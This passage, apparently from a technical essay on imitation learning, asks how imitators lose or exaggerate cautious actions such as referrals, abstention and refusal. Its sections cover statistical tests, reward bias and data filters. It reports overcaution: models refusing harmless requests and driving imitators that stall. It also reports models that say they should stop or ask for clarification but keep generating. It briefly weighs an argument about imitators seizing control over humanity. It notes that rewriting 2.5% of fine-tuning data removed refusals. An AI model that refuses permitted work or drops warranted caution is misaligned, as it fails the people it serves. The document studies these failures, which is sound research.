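Contradictory documents arrive once in 1,000 requests, so an office would have to process about 59,000 requests to see 59 of them. It can instead give the imitator 59 such requests directly. If the imitator refers all 59, the office can be 95% confident that it refers more than 95% of such requests, because an imitator that refers 95% or fewer would refer all 59 less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 = 0.048).

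In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) apply bounds of this kind to robots trained by behaviour cloning on human demonstrations. They note that robotics researchers commonly evaluate such policies with fewer than 50 trials. Even if a robot succeeds in all 50 of 50 trials, the lower bound on its success rate is only about 94%.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects good imitators. An imitator that refers 99% of contradictory requests has a 45% chance of missing at least one in a test of 59. If the office allows one miss, it needs 93 cases for the same guarantee, and this imitator then passes 76% of the time. Vincent and colleagues describe a tighter bound, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. It needs fewer cases, but two analysts with the same results can get different answers.

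These bounds assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise deciding beforehand how many trials to run and how to choose them. An analyst who keeps testing until the imitator refers 59 cases in a row will eventually pass almost any imitator. One that refers 95% of the time would reach that streak after about 390 cases on average.

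The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Fifty-nine copies of one contradictory invoice test only one case. If requests need referral for 100 different reasons, 59 cases leave at least 41 reasons untested. The office should also include unusual but harmless requests, such as invoices in a new layout, because otherwise an imitator that refers everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

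The clerk refers a tenth of requests from new suppliers, so the standard for the imitator is 10% rather than 100%. If the imitator has kept the clerk's rate, 29 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one referral.

### The own-run test

The office now lets the imitator's decisions affect which requests arrive next, either in a simulation or with someone checking each payment before it goes out. The old records may contain nothing like the resulting requests, so the clerk reviews them and marks the ones they would have referred.

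The office should count runs rather than requests, because failures within a run are not independent. In the earlier fraud example, a single wrong approval could lead to dozens more. If 59 runs pass without a failure, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs of that length would fail, but it learns little about longer runs. A single run of 1,000 requests may well contain no contradictory documents, but the chance that five such runs all lack them is under 1%.

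| Ordinary test | Rare-case test | Own-run test | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | No loss large enough for these tests to detect |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The imitator has lost a rare cautious action, without visible harm so far |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The imitator has lost a rare cautious action, and trouble builds up that the clerk's checks would have caught |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The imitator has lost caution in a rare situation that did not arise in its runs |
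| Pass | Fail | Fail | The imitator has lost caution in a rare situation and reaches that situation by itself |
| Fail | Fail | Pass or fail | The imitator has lost both kinds of caution, or a general fault blocks referrals |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The imitator reaches situations that the other tests did not cover, or acts cautiously too late |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an imitator makes spot checks at the right rate and refers all contradictory documents, but pays invoices a few days later than the clerk did. Suppliers therefore start sending second copies, and these duplicates grow to 1% of requests. The clerk almost never received duplicates and would have referred them. The imitator pays most of these invoices twice, because neither its training records nor the first two tests contained any duplicates.

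The office can investigate such a failure by giving the imitator the mishandled requests again, one at a time. If it still approves them, the rare-case test should have included that kind of situation. If it now refers them, the failure was caused by something that differs between a run and an isolated request, such as the imitator's own earlier decisions.

All three tests can miss caution whose cause is absent from the office's data, as with the clerk's unrecorded phone calls. They also measure only how much caution remains, not whether equally rare neutral behaviour has declined too.

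### When caution comes too late

An imitator can be cautious as often as its demonstrator but at the wrong moments. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that carry out long tasks with incomplete instructions. A question about the task's goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, as the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed fell from 0.78 to the baseline. A question about missing inputs kept some of its value until about halfway. Asking any question after the midpoint gave worse results than never asking.

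A retention ratio should count only cautious actions taken in time. If the imitator refers all of 100 contradictory requests, but refers 40 of them after the payment has gone out, its ratio is 1 if all referrals count and 0.6 if only the timely ones do. To detect late referrals, the rare-case test has to present each case from start to finish and log the step at which the imitator acts.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that the right time to ask depends substantially on the task. They compared the timing profiles of four models and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 among those that had covered the same tasks, but only 0.34 to 0.67 across all four. An office could therefore work out a deadline for each kind of request once and reuse it for later imitators.

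### Three scores that can hide a loss

*Average reward.* Suppose the office scores 1 point for a request it pays without trouble and 0 for a referral, because referrals cause delay. As long as no fraud occurs, an imitator of Clerk A that never refers scores 1 per request, slightly more than the clerk's 0.999. Now suppose each wrong approval loses the office 500 points. An imitator of Clerk B that approves all contradictory documents loses about half a point per request in the long run. But 90% of trials with 100 requests contain no contradictory documents, and in those it scores the same as the clerk.

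*Held-out loss* is the log loss on recorded decisions that the office kept out of training. If a held-out set of Clerk A's requests contains no referral, an imitator that never refers gets a lower loss than one that matches the clerk exactly. A larger set would correct this, but it would still leave out situations that only the imitator's own decisions bring about.

*Overall referral rate.* An imitator of Clerk B can match the clerk's referral rate by referring requests at random, and its rate can rise even as it provides less protection. In the fraud example, the first wrong approval raises the share of contradictory requests to 1 in 10. An imitator that refers 60% of them will then refer 6% of all its requests, 60 times the clerk's rate. A manager who saw only the referral rate might think the imitator too careful, even though it was wrongly approving 4% of all requests.

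### Looking at the worst runs

Because the damage often falls in a small share of runs, some researchers measure the worst runs instead of the average. The usual measure is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For a cost Z and a level α, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.9, this is the average loss in the worst 10% of runs. In the fraud example, the imitator that approves every contradictory request makes an average of 0.6 wrong approvals per run of 100 requests, but about 90% of runs contain none. Nearly all the wrong approvals fall in the worst 10% of runs, so the CVaR is about 6.

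In 2017, Santara, Naik and colleagues used this measure to examine GAIL on five simulated control tasks in *RAIL* (Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, not the 2026 paper of the same name). Cost here is the negative of reward, so lower numbers are better. In histograms of 250 runs each, GAIL's imitators had heavier tails of high costs than their demonstrators on a one-legged hopping task and a walking humanoid task. They then calculated the CVaR at α = 0.9 from samples of 50 runs.

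| Task | CVaR of the demonstrator | CVaR of GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| Hopping on one leg | −2,675 | −1,348 |
| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | −3,357 | −2,221 |
| Walking on two legs | −2,311 | −3,359 |
| Walking humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 |

GAIL did worse than the demonstrator on four tasks and better on one. With 50 runs, the worst 10% is only five runs, so one more or one fewer fall can change a figure considerably. CVaR can also be poor without a heavy tail. On the reaching task, GAIL's CVaR was about twice the demonstrator's, although its histogram showed no heavy tail.

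Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, could not reproduce such poor tails with the same GAIL code. They point out that the original tasks are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policies, and that one gradient in *RAIL* appears to be wrong. When they added noise to the hopping and two-legged walking tasks, GAIL's average reward was 11% and 14% below the demonstrator's over all runs, and 12% and 17% below over the worst 30% of runs. Most of the gap in the worst runs is therefore what one would expect from an imitator that is somewhat worse in general.

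They also prove a result that gives a reason to check the tail separately. Suppose the imitator's frequencies of situation-action pairs are within a distance δ of the demonstrator's. This distance is how far, on average, one would have to move probability to make the two match. In the worst case, their average costs over the worst share α of runs differ by at least δ/α, which is ten times δ for the worst 10%. Closely matching frequencies, as GAIL aims to do, therefore does not guarantee a close match in the worst runs.

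None of these experiments measured caution. The demonstrators in *RAIL* were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people, and the costs came from the task's own score. A heavy tail can also have different causes. In the payments office, the same high-cost runs could come from an imitator that had stopped making spot checks or from one that approved contradictory documents. A low CVaR doesn't mean that the imitator is a faithful copy, either. *RAIL* added CVaR to GAIL's training objective, and the new imitators had a lower CVaR than their demonstrators on three of the five tasks. An office can use a high CVaR as a sign that something is wrong, but it needs the three tests to find out what.

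### Language models that name the cautious move

Language models answer so many requests that even very rare behaviour matters. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from small tests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and they used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method suits cases where the imitator has lost caution like Clerk B's, because a few inputs account for most of the danger. It would help less with caution like Clerk A's, because no ordinary request stands out as the one the imitator should have referred.

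Another approach is to search for extreme responses without losing track of how rare they are. Finding one response with probability p by random sampling takes about 1/p attempts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reduce this number with a method called RARETRAP:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts from the vocabulary of a chosen language model.
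2. Score how extreme each response is, and keep the top tenth.
3. Vary the prompts behind that tenth to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes the response below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target, and multiply the shares together.

They scored responses by length and by repetition. For Qwen3-14B, the cut-off rose to 330 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then to 562. Of the 1,000 responses in this last group, 39.4% reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they estimated a probability of about 0.03% from 3,700 responses. A random sample of that size would be expected to contain only one.

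Eshra and colleagues stress that these numbers are not failure rates in ordinary use. The prompts were mostly unreadable strings of characters, and taking the vocabulary from a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers compared their method with direct sampling in only four cases, and the two agreed in those cases.

The text of the responses is more informative about caution. Eshra and colleagues report that models often identified the prompt as unreadable and named a sensible next step, such as stopping or asking for clarification, but then kept generating. A Nemotron model wrote that it should ask for clarification, then produced another 19,498 tokens of analysis. A Qwen model wrote a polite request to resend the text, labelled it final, and then kept revising it until the response reached the length limit.

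The paper selects these examples as illustrations and does not count how often each pattern occurs. It also has no human demonstrator for comparison, so it cannot give a retention ratio. But it does show how an analyst is likely to mismeasure caution. Searching the responses for phrases such as "ask for clarification" would wrongly classify many of them as cautious. The count should include only cases where the model asked the user a question and waited for the answer.

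### How long an observer would have to watch

A sufficiently good imitator might be expected to keep its demonstrator's caution, because losing it would make the two distinguishable. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) uses an argument of this kind about human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and anyone could tell it from a human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

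The argument is much weaker when applied to a missing referral. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an observer watches Clerk A or an imitator that never refers. The observer's best strategy is to guess "clerk" after seeing any referral and "imitator" otherwise. After n requests, the guess is right with probability

1 − ½ × 0.999^n

Suppose an observer sees decisions made by either the clerk or an imitator that never refers requests, with both equally likely. The observer's best guess about which one made them would be right 50.05% of the time after one request, 55% after 100, 82% after 1,000 and 97.5% after 3,000. An imitator that refers half as often as the clerk would take far longer to identify. Seizing control of humanity would reveal an imitator at once, but a wrongly omitted referral is harder to detect because it is an approval, and the clerk approves 999 requests out of 1,000.

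An observer who only watches ordinary requests needs as long for Clerk B as for Clerk A. But an observer who can submit requests with contradictory documents needs only one, if the imitator always approves such requests.

Greater ability does not remove the problem either, because even a perfect learner may have been trained on a sample without referrals.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns only extinction, so it could hold for an imitator that approves every fraudulent invoice. The part of their argument about what people would do with total control is also less secure than the part about gaining it. No demonstration shows anyone with total control, so an imitator that somehow gained it would have to extrapolate, as it does in any other situation in the missing mass. They would presumably reply that an imitator of humans would not gain total control.

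They also limit the argument to systems trained to resemble humans, and contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term and are rewarded in training for competence instead. The argument does not automatically extend to an imitator that later goes through reinforcement learning, because it is no longer trained only to be indistinguishable from humans.

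## Whether caution is lost because it is caution or because it is rare

When an imitator of Clerk A refers too few requests, the only cause may be that referrals are rare. But something may also have reduced referrals in particular, such as a filter on the records or a reward that favoured approvals.

### Exchanging the names of two actions

Clerk A's referrals and early payments are equally rare, at one request in 1,000 each. Take the clerk's records and exchange the two names throughout, so that every referral becomes an early payment and every early payment becomes a referral. Then exchange the names of the imitator's options in the same way. If σ(a) is the new name of action a, and π_σ is the imitator with its options renamed, then

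π_σ(σ(a)|s) = π(a|s)

for every record. The log loss depends only on these probabilities, so it stays the same. Ten referrals and ten early payments in 10,000 requests therefore teach the imitator a rate of 0.1% for both.

In principle, whether a rare action is cautious makes no difference to adversarial methods either. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence depend only on the frequencies of situation-action pairs, so renaming the pairs changes none of them. A system that always takes the most probable action likewise drops both referrals and early payments.

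*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning of language models as the log loss summed over the tokens of each response. No term in this sum depends on whether the response is a refusal.

Under this argument, an individual imitator can still keep one habit better than the other by chance. A set of 1,000 requests has a 23% chance of containing at least one early payment but no referrals, and the same chance of the reverse. A single imitator that has lost its referrals but kept its early payments is therefore weak evidence of selective loss.

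For Clerk B, one has to swap the situations as well, exchanging contradictory documents with foreign-currency invoices. The loss again stays the same, but the two kinds of request may not be equally easy for a real network to recognise. The currency is a code on the form, whereas detecting a contradiction requires comparing two totals. An imitator could keep the habit for foreign invoices and lose the referrals only because contradictions are harder to detect.

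### What makes the names matter

The renaming argument assumes that the learner starts with no preference between the two actions. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of other text before it is trained on the clerk's records, so it may already have one. Suppose its earlier training is equivalent to 1,000 requests with one early payment and no referrals. If it then trains on 1,000 of the clerk's requests with one of each, it learns a rate of 2/2,000, or 0.1%, for early payments and 1/2,000, or 0.05%, for referrals. With 100,000 of the clerk's requests and 100 of each action, the rates are 0.100% and 0.099%. A preference from earlier training can therefore cause selective loss, but the effect shrinks as the number of records grows.

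A rare action may also be easier to learn if it resembles common ones. An early payment has a payee, an amount and an account, just like an ordinary payment. An imitator that writes out its decisions practises nearly all of this on every approval, but it has only ten examples of how to write a referral. It may learn early payments better for this reason alone. Any rare action that looks unlike the common ones could be harder to learn for the same reason, whether or not it is cautious.

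The other causes lie outside the imitation loss. People choose which records to train on, adversarial methods convert the discriminator's score into a reward, and developers often train the finished imitator further for another purpose. Any of these steps can affect referrals and early payments differently.

### Equal losses can do unequal harm

Suppose the imitator makes half as many referrals and half as many early payments as the clerk. The loss is not selective, but the office will care far more about the missing referrals. If a referral prevents an average of $1,000 in fraud and an early payment earns a $5 discount, then over 100,000 requests the 50 missing referrals cost $50,000 and the 50 missing early payments cost $250.

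Hardly anyone investigates a missing habit that did no harm. An auditor will notice the fraud long before anyone counts the early payments. A collection of incidents in which imitators lost their caution would therefore be poor evidence that they lose caution selectively.

### A matched comparison

Comparing referrals with early payments shows how much of a loss rarity explains, provided that the two habits have the same frequency, occur in the same kind of situation and are equally difficult to learn. Here is an example:

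| Action | Clerk's rate | Imitator's rate | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| Early payment | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5 |

If referrals had declined only as much as early payments, the imitator would refer 0.05% of requests. It refers 0.02%, or 0.4 times as many. Rarity therefore accounts for referrals falling by half, and the further drop from 0.05% to 0.02% must have another cause.

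The result is only as reliable as the match between the cautious habit and the neutral one. Early payments may be unusually easy to learn, so several neutral habits are better than one. The analyst should also train several imitators, because chance in training can change how cautious they are. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes two driving imitators trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. One braked less readily and had more collisions, while the other had fewer collisions but often ran out of time because it kept stopping when there was no danger. If an analyst had trained only one of them, the conclusion about caution could have depended on the seed.

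An analyst can also turn the renaming argument into an experiment by training some imitators on the original records and others on records with the two names exchanged. If both groups lose more of the actions labelled "refer" in their records, the cause is tied to the name, as a preference from earlier training would be. If both lose more of the clerk's actual referrals, the cause lies in the requests the clerk referred, which may be harder to recognise.

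No published experiment on human demonstrations appears to have made this kind of matched comparison. The available studies examine particular causes that could produce selective loss, and most use demonstrations from programs or other models.

### Rewards that discourage stopping

Some cautious actions, such as declining the task or handing over to a supervisor, end the episode (one run of a task from start to finish). *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that adversarial imitation can favour or discourage such actions regardless of what the demonstrator did.

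The problem comes from how these methods turn the discriminator's estimate, D, into a reward. Two common choices are −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, and ln D, which is never positive. The usual implementation gives a reward of 0 once an episode has ended.

Suppose D is 0.5 at every step, meaning the discriminator cannot distinguish the two. With the positive reward, every step earns 0.69. At a discount of 0.99, continuing forever is worth 0.69 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 69, while having stopped is worth 0, so the imitator has a strong incentive not to stop. With the negative reward, continuing forever is worth −69, and the incentive to stop as soon as possible is equally strong.

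The discriminator could in theory correct this by rewarding referrals highly when the imitator makes too few of them. If the clerk refers with frequency P and the imitator with frequency Q, the positive reward from an ideal discriminator for a referral is ln(1 + P/Q). For a referral that ends an endless episode to be worth as much as continuing, the imitator would have to refer about 10^30 times less often than the clerk. With only ten steps left, the factor would still be about 750. These figures assume that D stays at 0.5 for everything else.

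Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three situations. The demonstrator goes from the first to the second, then to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator that steps back once before finishing takes four steps instead of two. With their discriminator values, natural logarithms and a discount of 0.99, the imitator's route earns a total reward of 2.44 and the demonstrator's earns 1.78, even though the backward step itself earns nothing.

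The same bias can make an imitator look skilful. In a simulated hopping task where a fall ends the episode, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every pair, so the imitator learned nothing from the demonstrations. It still scored about 1,000 points because the positive reward encouraged it to stay upright. That was roughly a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

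Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the method on demonstrations from people wearing a virtual-reality headset, who controlled a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With 600 demonstrations and the positive reward, the imitator failed completely. They then added an artificial situation to represent a finished episode and had the discriminator score it like any other. Finishing could now earn as much reward as continuing, and the imitator quickly learned the tasks. The people ended episodes because they had completed the task, not out of caution, but the reward is the same for either reason. This is good evidence that the choice of reward can suppress something people did in every demonstration.

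The repair has a weakness when an episode can end in more than one way. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested it on small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In another, the episode ended at either the goal or a patch of lava. Their version of the repaired method did poorly on such tasks, as did the negative reward. They argue that much of the reward comes from finishing, so the imitator may not learn which ending the demonstrator chose. In the payments office, an imitator might close a suspicious request as complete instead of referring it, and still receive most of the reward for finishing.

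Jena and colleagues propose the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which is positive for pairs that look like the demonstrator's and negative for others. They show that with an ideal discriminator, copying the demonstrator earns more than looping or stopping early. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that imitators trained with AIRL, which uses the same formula, often learn to end episodes quickly, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the imitator and most rewards are negative. The proof assumes an ideal discriminator and does not guarantee that training will produce one. The demonstrator in these grid worlds was a trained policy that supplied 1,000 runs, so the tests do not show how the reward handles rare human caution.

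In a matched comparison, early payments would be a poor control for referrals that end an episode. A better control would be a neutral action that also ends the episode, such as logging off for lunch. If the imitator loses referrals and log-offs to the same degree, it loses referrals because they end the episode rather than because they are cautious.

### Filters that remove caution before training

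Data preparation can cause selective loss even when training does not. Suppose the office keeps only the requests that the clerk completed. The supervisor completes all referred requests, so this filter deletes every referral and keeps every early payment. An imitator that learned the remaining records perfectly would have a retention ratio of 0 for referrals and about 1 for early payments. A filter that cuts pauses longer than five minutes would also remove the clerk's most careful checks but keep the final decisions.

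These examples illustrate a mechanism and are not documented cases, but filtering demonstrations is common. Codevilla and colleagues collected more than 400 hours of simulated driving, used simple rules to remove simulation failures, duplicates and "edge cases", and built a training set of 100 hours. A rule that treated long stops as edge cases would have removed cautious actions, but there is no reason to think this happened, because their imitators tended to stop too much.

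An office can check for the problem before training by comparing the share of referrals that pass the filter with the share of early payments that do. If all the early payments and none of the referrals remain, the office doesn't need to train an imitator to find the cause.

### Changing the examples that teach abstention

Luo and colleagues studied how deleting or changing part of a language model's fine-tuning data affects abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer to a question that has no reliable one. They used four models with about one to seven billion parameters.

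They first wrote 300 test questions that called for abstention, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false. They then used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. This identified the examples that should do most to strengthen or weaken abstention. Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the training data at a time, in one of three ways:

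- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight in the loss.
- They kept the instructions but rewrote the responses, either to abstain or to answer.

After each change, they retrained the model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order. Deleting or reweighting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses had much larger effects. Abstention rose when the new responses were abstentions and fell when they were answers, and the change was larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

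The weak effect of deletion suggests that removing a few cautious examples may do little harm if many others teach the same habit. It does not show that a filter could safely remove nearly all of them. Rewriting had large effects in both directions, as the renaming argument would lead us to expect, because the model learns whatever the responses contain. But the study cannot measure selective loss, because its random examples control for the choice of examples and do not show how well the model keeps an equally rare habit that is not cautious.

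A further experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that refusal may be easier to remove than to add. They rewrote a random 2.5% of the training responses for one of the larger models. When the new responses discouraged refusal, the model's scores fell on all five tests of harmful requests, from 0.792 to 0.346 on one of them. When the new responses encouraged refusal, none of the five scores changed by more than about 0.02. This may be because refusing random, mostly harmless requests teaches a model little about harmful ones, whereas agreeing to everything directly contradicts its refusals. The experiment had no neutral habit for comparison, so it can't show whether caution was unusually fragile or whether any habit would have been as easy to overwrite.

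### Rewards that come after imitation

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. A model that loses caution during reinforcement learning may have imitated the demonstrations perfectly until then, so an analyst should measure the retention ratio before and after each stage.

Scoring alone can be enough to remove "I don't know" from a model's answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. According to *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that such incentives lead language models to guess.

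*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary versions they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even though reasoning training had improved their answers. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer.

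This comparison does not isolate the effect of reward because one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill, learned by imitating the outputs of a larger model. A second experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is more informative because it used versions of a single model, Tülu 3, saved after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences generally increased abstention, but reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced it.

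One important exception was that supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions that left out necessary context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few of these questions. If so, the model lost caution in the same way as an imitator of Clerk B that never saw contradictory documents, and training need not have discouraged caution itself. Small differences between training stages deserve little weight, because another model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time in a check.

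Later rewards can also increase caution. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know" but subtracted λ points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p), so it should answer only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and about 91% for λ = 10. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 increased abstention from almost zero to 34% and reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. Simply telling models about the penalty was much less effective. When Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models of penalties as high as 100 points, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions.

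A large penalty can also make a model too cautious. On logic puzzles, a model trained with λ = 20 abstained every time. This was a failure of training and not the best response to the penalty, because a model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with λ = 20, while always abstaining scores 0.

Liang and colleagues rewarded abstention directly. They first fine-tuned a small model on answers and abstentions written by a larger one, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. The model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It lost a point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. The table shows how often different versions abstained.

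| Version | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 12.5% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 20.4% |
| Both stages, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so its caution was often misplaced. Either stage of training greatly reduced this problem. When training included no unanswerable questions, abstaining could only lose points, and the model almost stopped doing it. The effect of reinforcement learning on caution therefore depends on the training questions and on how many points the model gets for abstaining.

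None of these studies gives a retention ratio, because they compare models with correct behaviour or with earlier versions of themselves, not with a human demonstrator. They show that caution can fall or rise, but not how much of the change is specific to caution, because they do not measure neutral behaviour that is equally rare.

### When imitation makes a system too cautious

Driving imitators often stop and fail to move again, which researchers call the *inertia problem*. If imitation had a general bias against caution, one would not expect imitators to be more cautious than their demonstrators in this way. Codevilla and colleagues studied the problem in a driving simulator, where the demonstrator was a program with full information about the road and the other traffic.

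If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the software records ten situations per second, about 299 records show it staying still and one shows it starting to move. An imitator can therefore learn to stay still whenever its speed is near zero, regardless of the light. It will match the demonstrator on nearly every record from the wait, but it may never leave the junction.

The training loss can make this worse. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference between the imitator's controls and the demonstrator's, and predicting the median minimises this loss. An imitator that relies on speed alone would therefore minimise its loss by predicting zero throttle for a stationary car, as long as the car stays still in more than half of the records that start with it stationary.

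The imitator needs its speed as an input to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so removing it would create other problems. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe the general mechanism in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Behaviour cloning trains the imitator to use anything that predicts the demonstrator's action, whether or not it caused the action, so an imitator with more information can perform worse.

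Codevilla and colleagues trained imitators on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that the inertia problem got worse with more data, as a larger share of runs failed because the car stayed still. They attribute this to the larger datasets not being diverse enough. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image helped it use visual clues, but some cars still got stuck.

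The inertia problem leaves the imitator with too much caution, but the action it loses is again the rare one, which for a stationary car is moving off. This supports the view that imitation tends to lose whatever is rare, resulting in too little caution when caution is rare and too much when it is common. The support is limited because the imitator also relied on the wrong clue, and one that used the light would have predicted easily when to move off.

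An imitator can be too cautious in one situation and not cautious enough in another. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports both inertia and collisions with other cars, and warns that curing inertia by making the car speed up might cause more collisions. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces inertia to a link between low speed and no acceleration. An average over all situations could hide both problems, because needless stops would offset missing ones.

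Language models can also extend refusals to requests that their examples did not cover. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) combined 20,000 general instructions with between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. Another language model, GPT-3.5, wrote these responses, most of which were refusals. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer without noticeably reducing their general ability. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds.

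The model may not be able to learn from the examples alone where caution should end. If every training request that contains the word "kill" is harmful and receives a refusal, refusing all such requests fits the data as well as refusing only the harmful ones. A model that learns the broader rule will be more cautious than its demonstrator in situations that the demonstrations left out. An imitator of Clerk B could also be more cautious than Clerk B if it learned to refer every request with two documents attached.

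Luo and colleagues (2026) found possible signs of the same problem. When they rewrote influential responses to encourage refusal, one model did better on tests of harmful requests. But its score on XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusal, fell from 0.516 to 0.252, which they interpret as a greater tendency to refuse harmless requests. The score also fell to 0.252 when they rewrote those responses to discourage refusal, so it may not measure only exaggerated caution.

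A high rate of caution can also reflect a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked language models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. Models that abstained more often on these also tended to abstain more often on real ones. A matched comparison therefore needs harmless cases too, as the rare-case test does.

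## Choosing a remedy for each kind of loss

An office whose imitator refers too few requests might simply count every recorded referral ten times in training. If w(s, a) is the weight of a record, log loss on the weighted records teaches the imitator

π(a|s) = w(s, a) × π_demonstrator(a|s) ÷ sum of w(s, a′) × π_demonstrator(a′|s) over every action a′

For Clerk A's ordinary requests, the learned referral rate becomes 10 × 0.001 ÷ (10 × 0.001 + 0.999), or about 1%, ten times the clerk's own rate. For Clerk B's contradictory requests, it is 10 ÷ (10 + 0), so the target stays at 100%. The distortion is worst for clerks whose rates fall between these two. If the clerk refers a tenth of the requests from new suppliers, the imitator learns to refer 53% of them. A system that always takes the most probable action would switch from referring none of these requests to referring all.

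The extra weight adds no information, so a sample with no referrals still has none after the office counts each referral ten times. An office that wants the weight for another reason, such as faster training, can correct the rate afterwards. If the imitator learned a rate q with referrals counted w times, the original rate is q ÷ (q + w(1 − q)). With w = 10, this turns Clerk A's 1% back into 0.1%.

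Weights that depend only on the situation cancel out of the formula. If the office counts all requests from new suppliers ten times, approvals included, the learned rate stays at 10%. The weights cancel only if the imitator can tell the situations apart. Suppose it notices only a clue that appears in every contradictory request and in 1% of the others. In the clerk's own records, 9% of requests with the clue are contradictory, so the imitator refers 9% of them. If the office fills half the data set with contradictory requests, that share rises to 99%, and the imitator refers nearly every harmless request that has the clue.

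### Restoring a rare cautious action

The right repair for Clerk A depends on where the referrals were lost. If the imitator's referral probabilities are close to 0.001 but it never refers anything, the office only has to stop it from always taking the most probable action. Sampling every action could make it worse at the rest of the job, so the office can sample only the decision to refer. The imitator then refers with its learned probability and otherwise takes the most probable of the remaining actions. This keeps the referral rate without adding randomness to its other choices.

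If the probabilities themselves are too low, the office should train with log loss, or add log loss to an adversarial objective, on enough records to estimate the rate. With 100,000 requests, the standard deviation of the learned rate is only about 10% of the true rate. Adversarial training on forward KL, as in FAIRL, is not a safe substitute because its reward can push a low referral rate even lower. If a filter deletes the referrals or a later reward discourages them, the office has to change the filter or the reward, because more demonstrations will not help for long.

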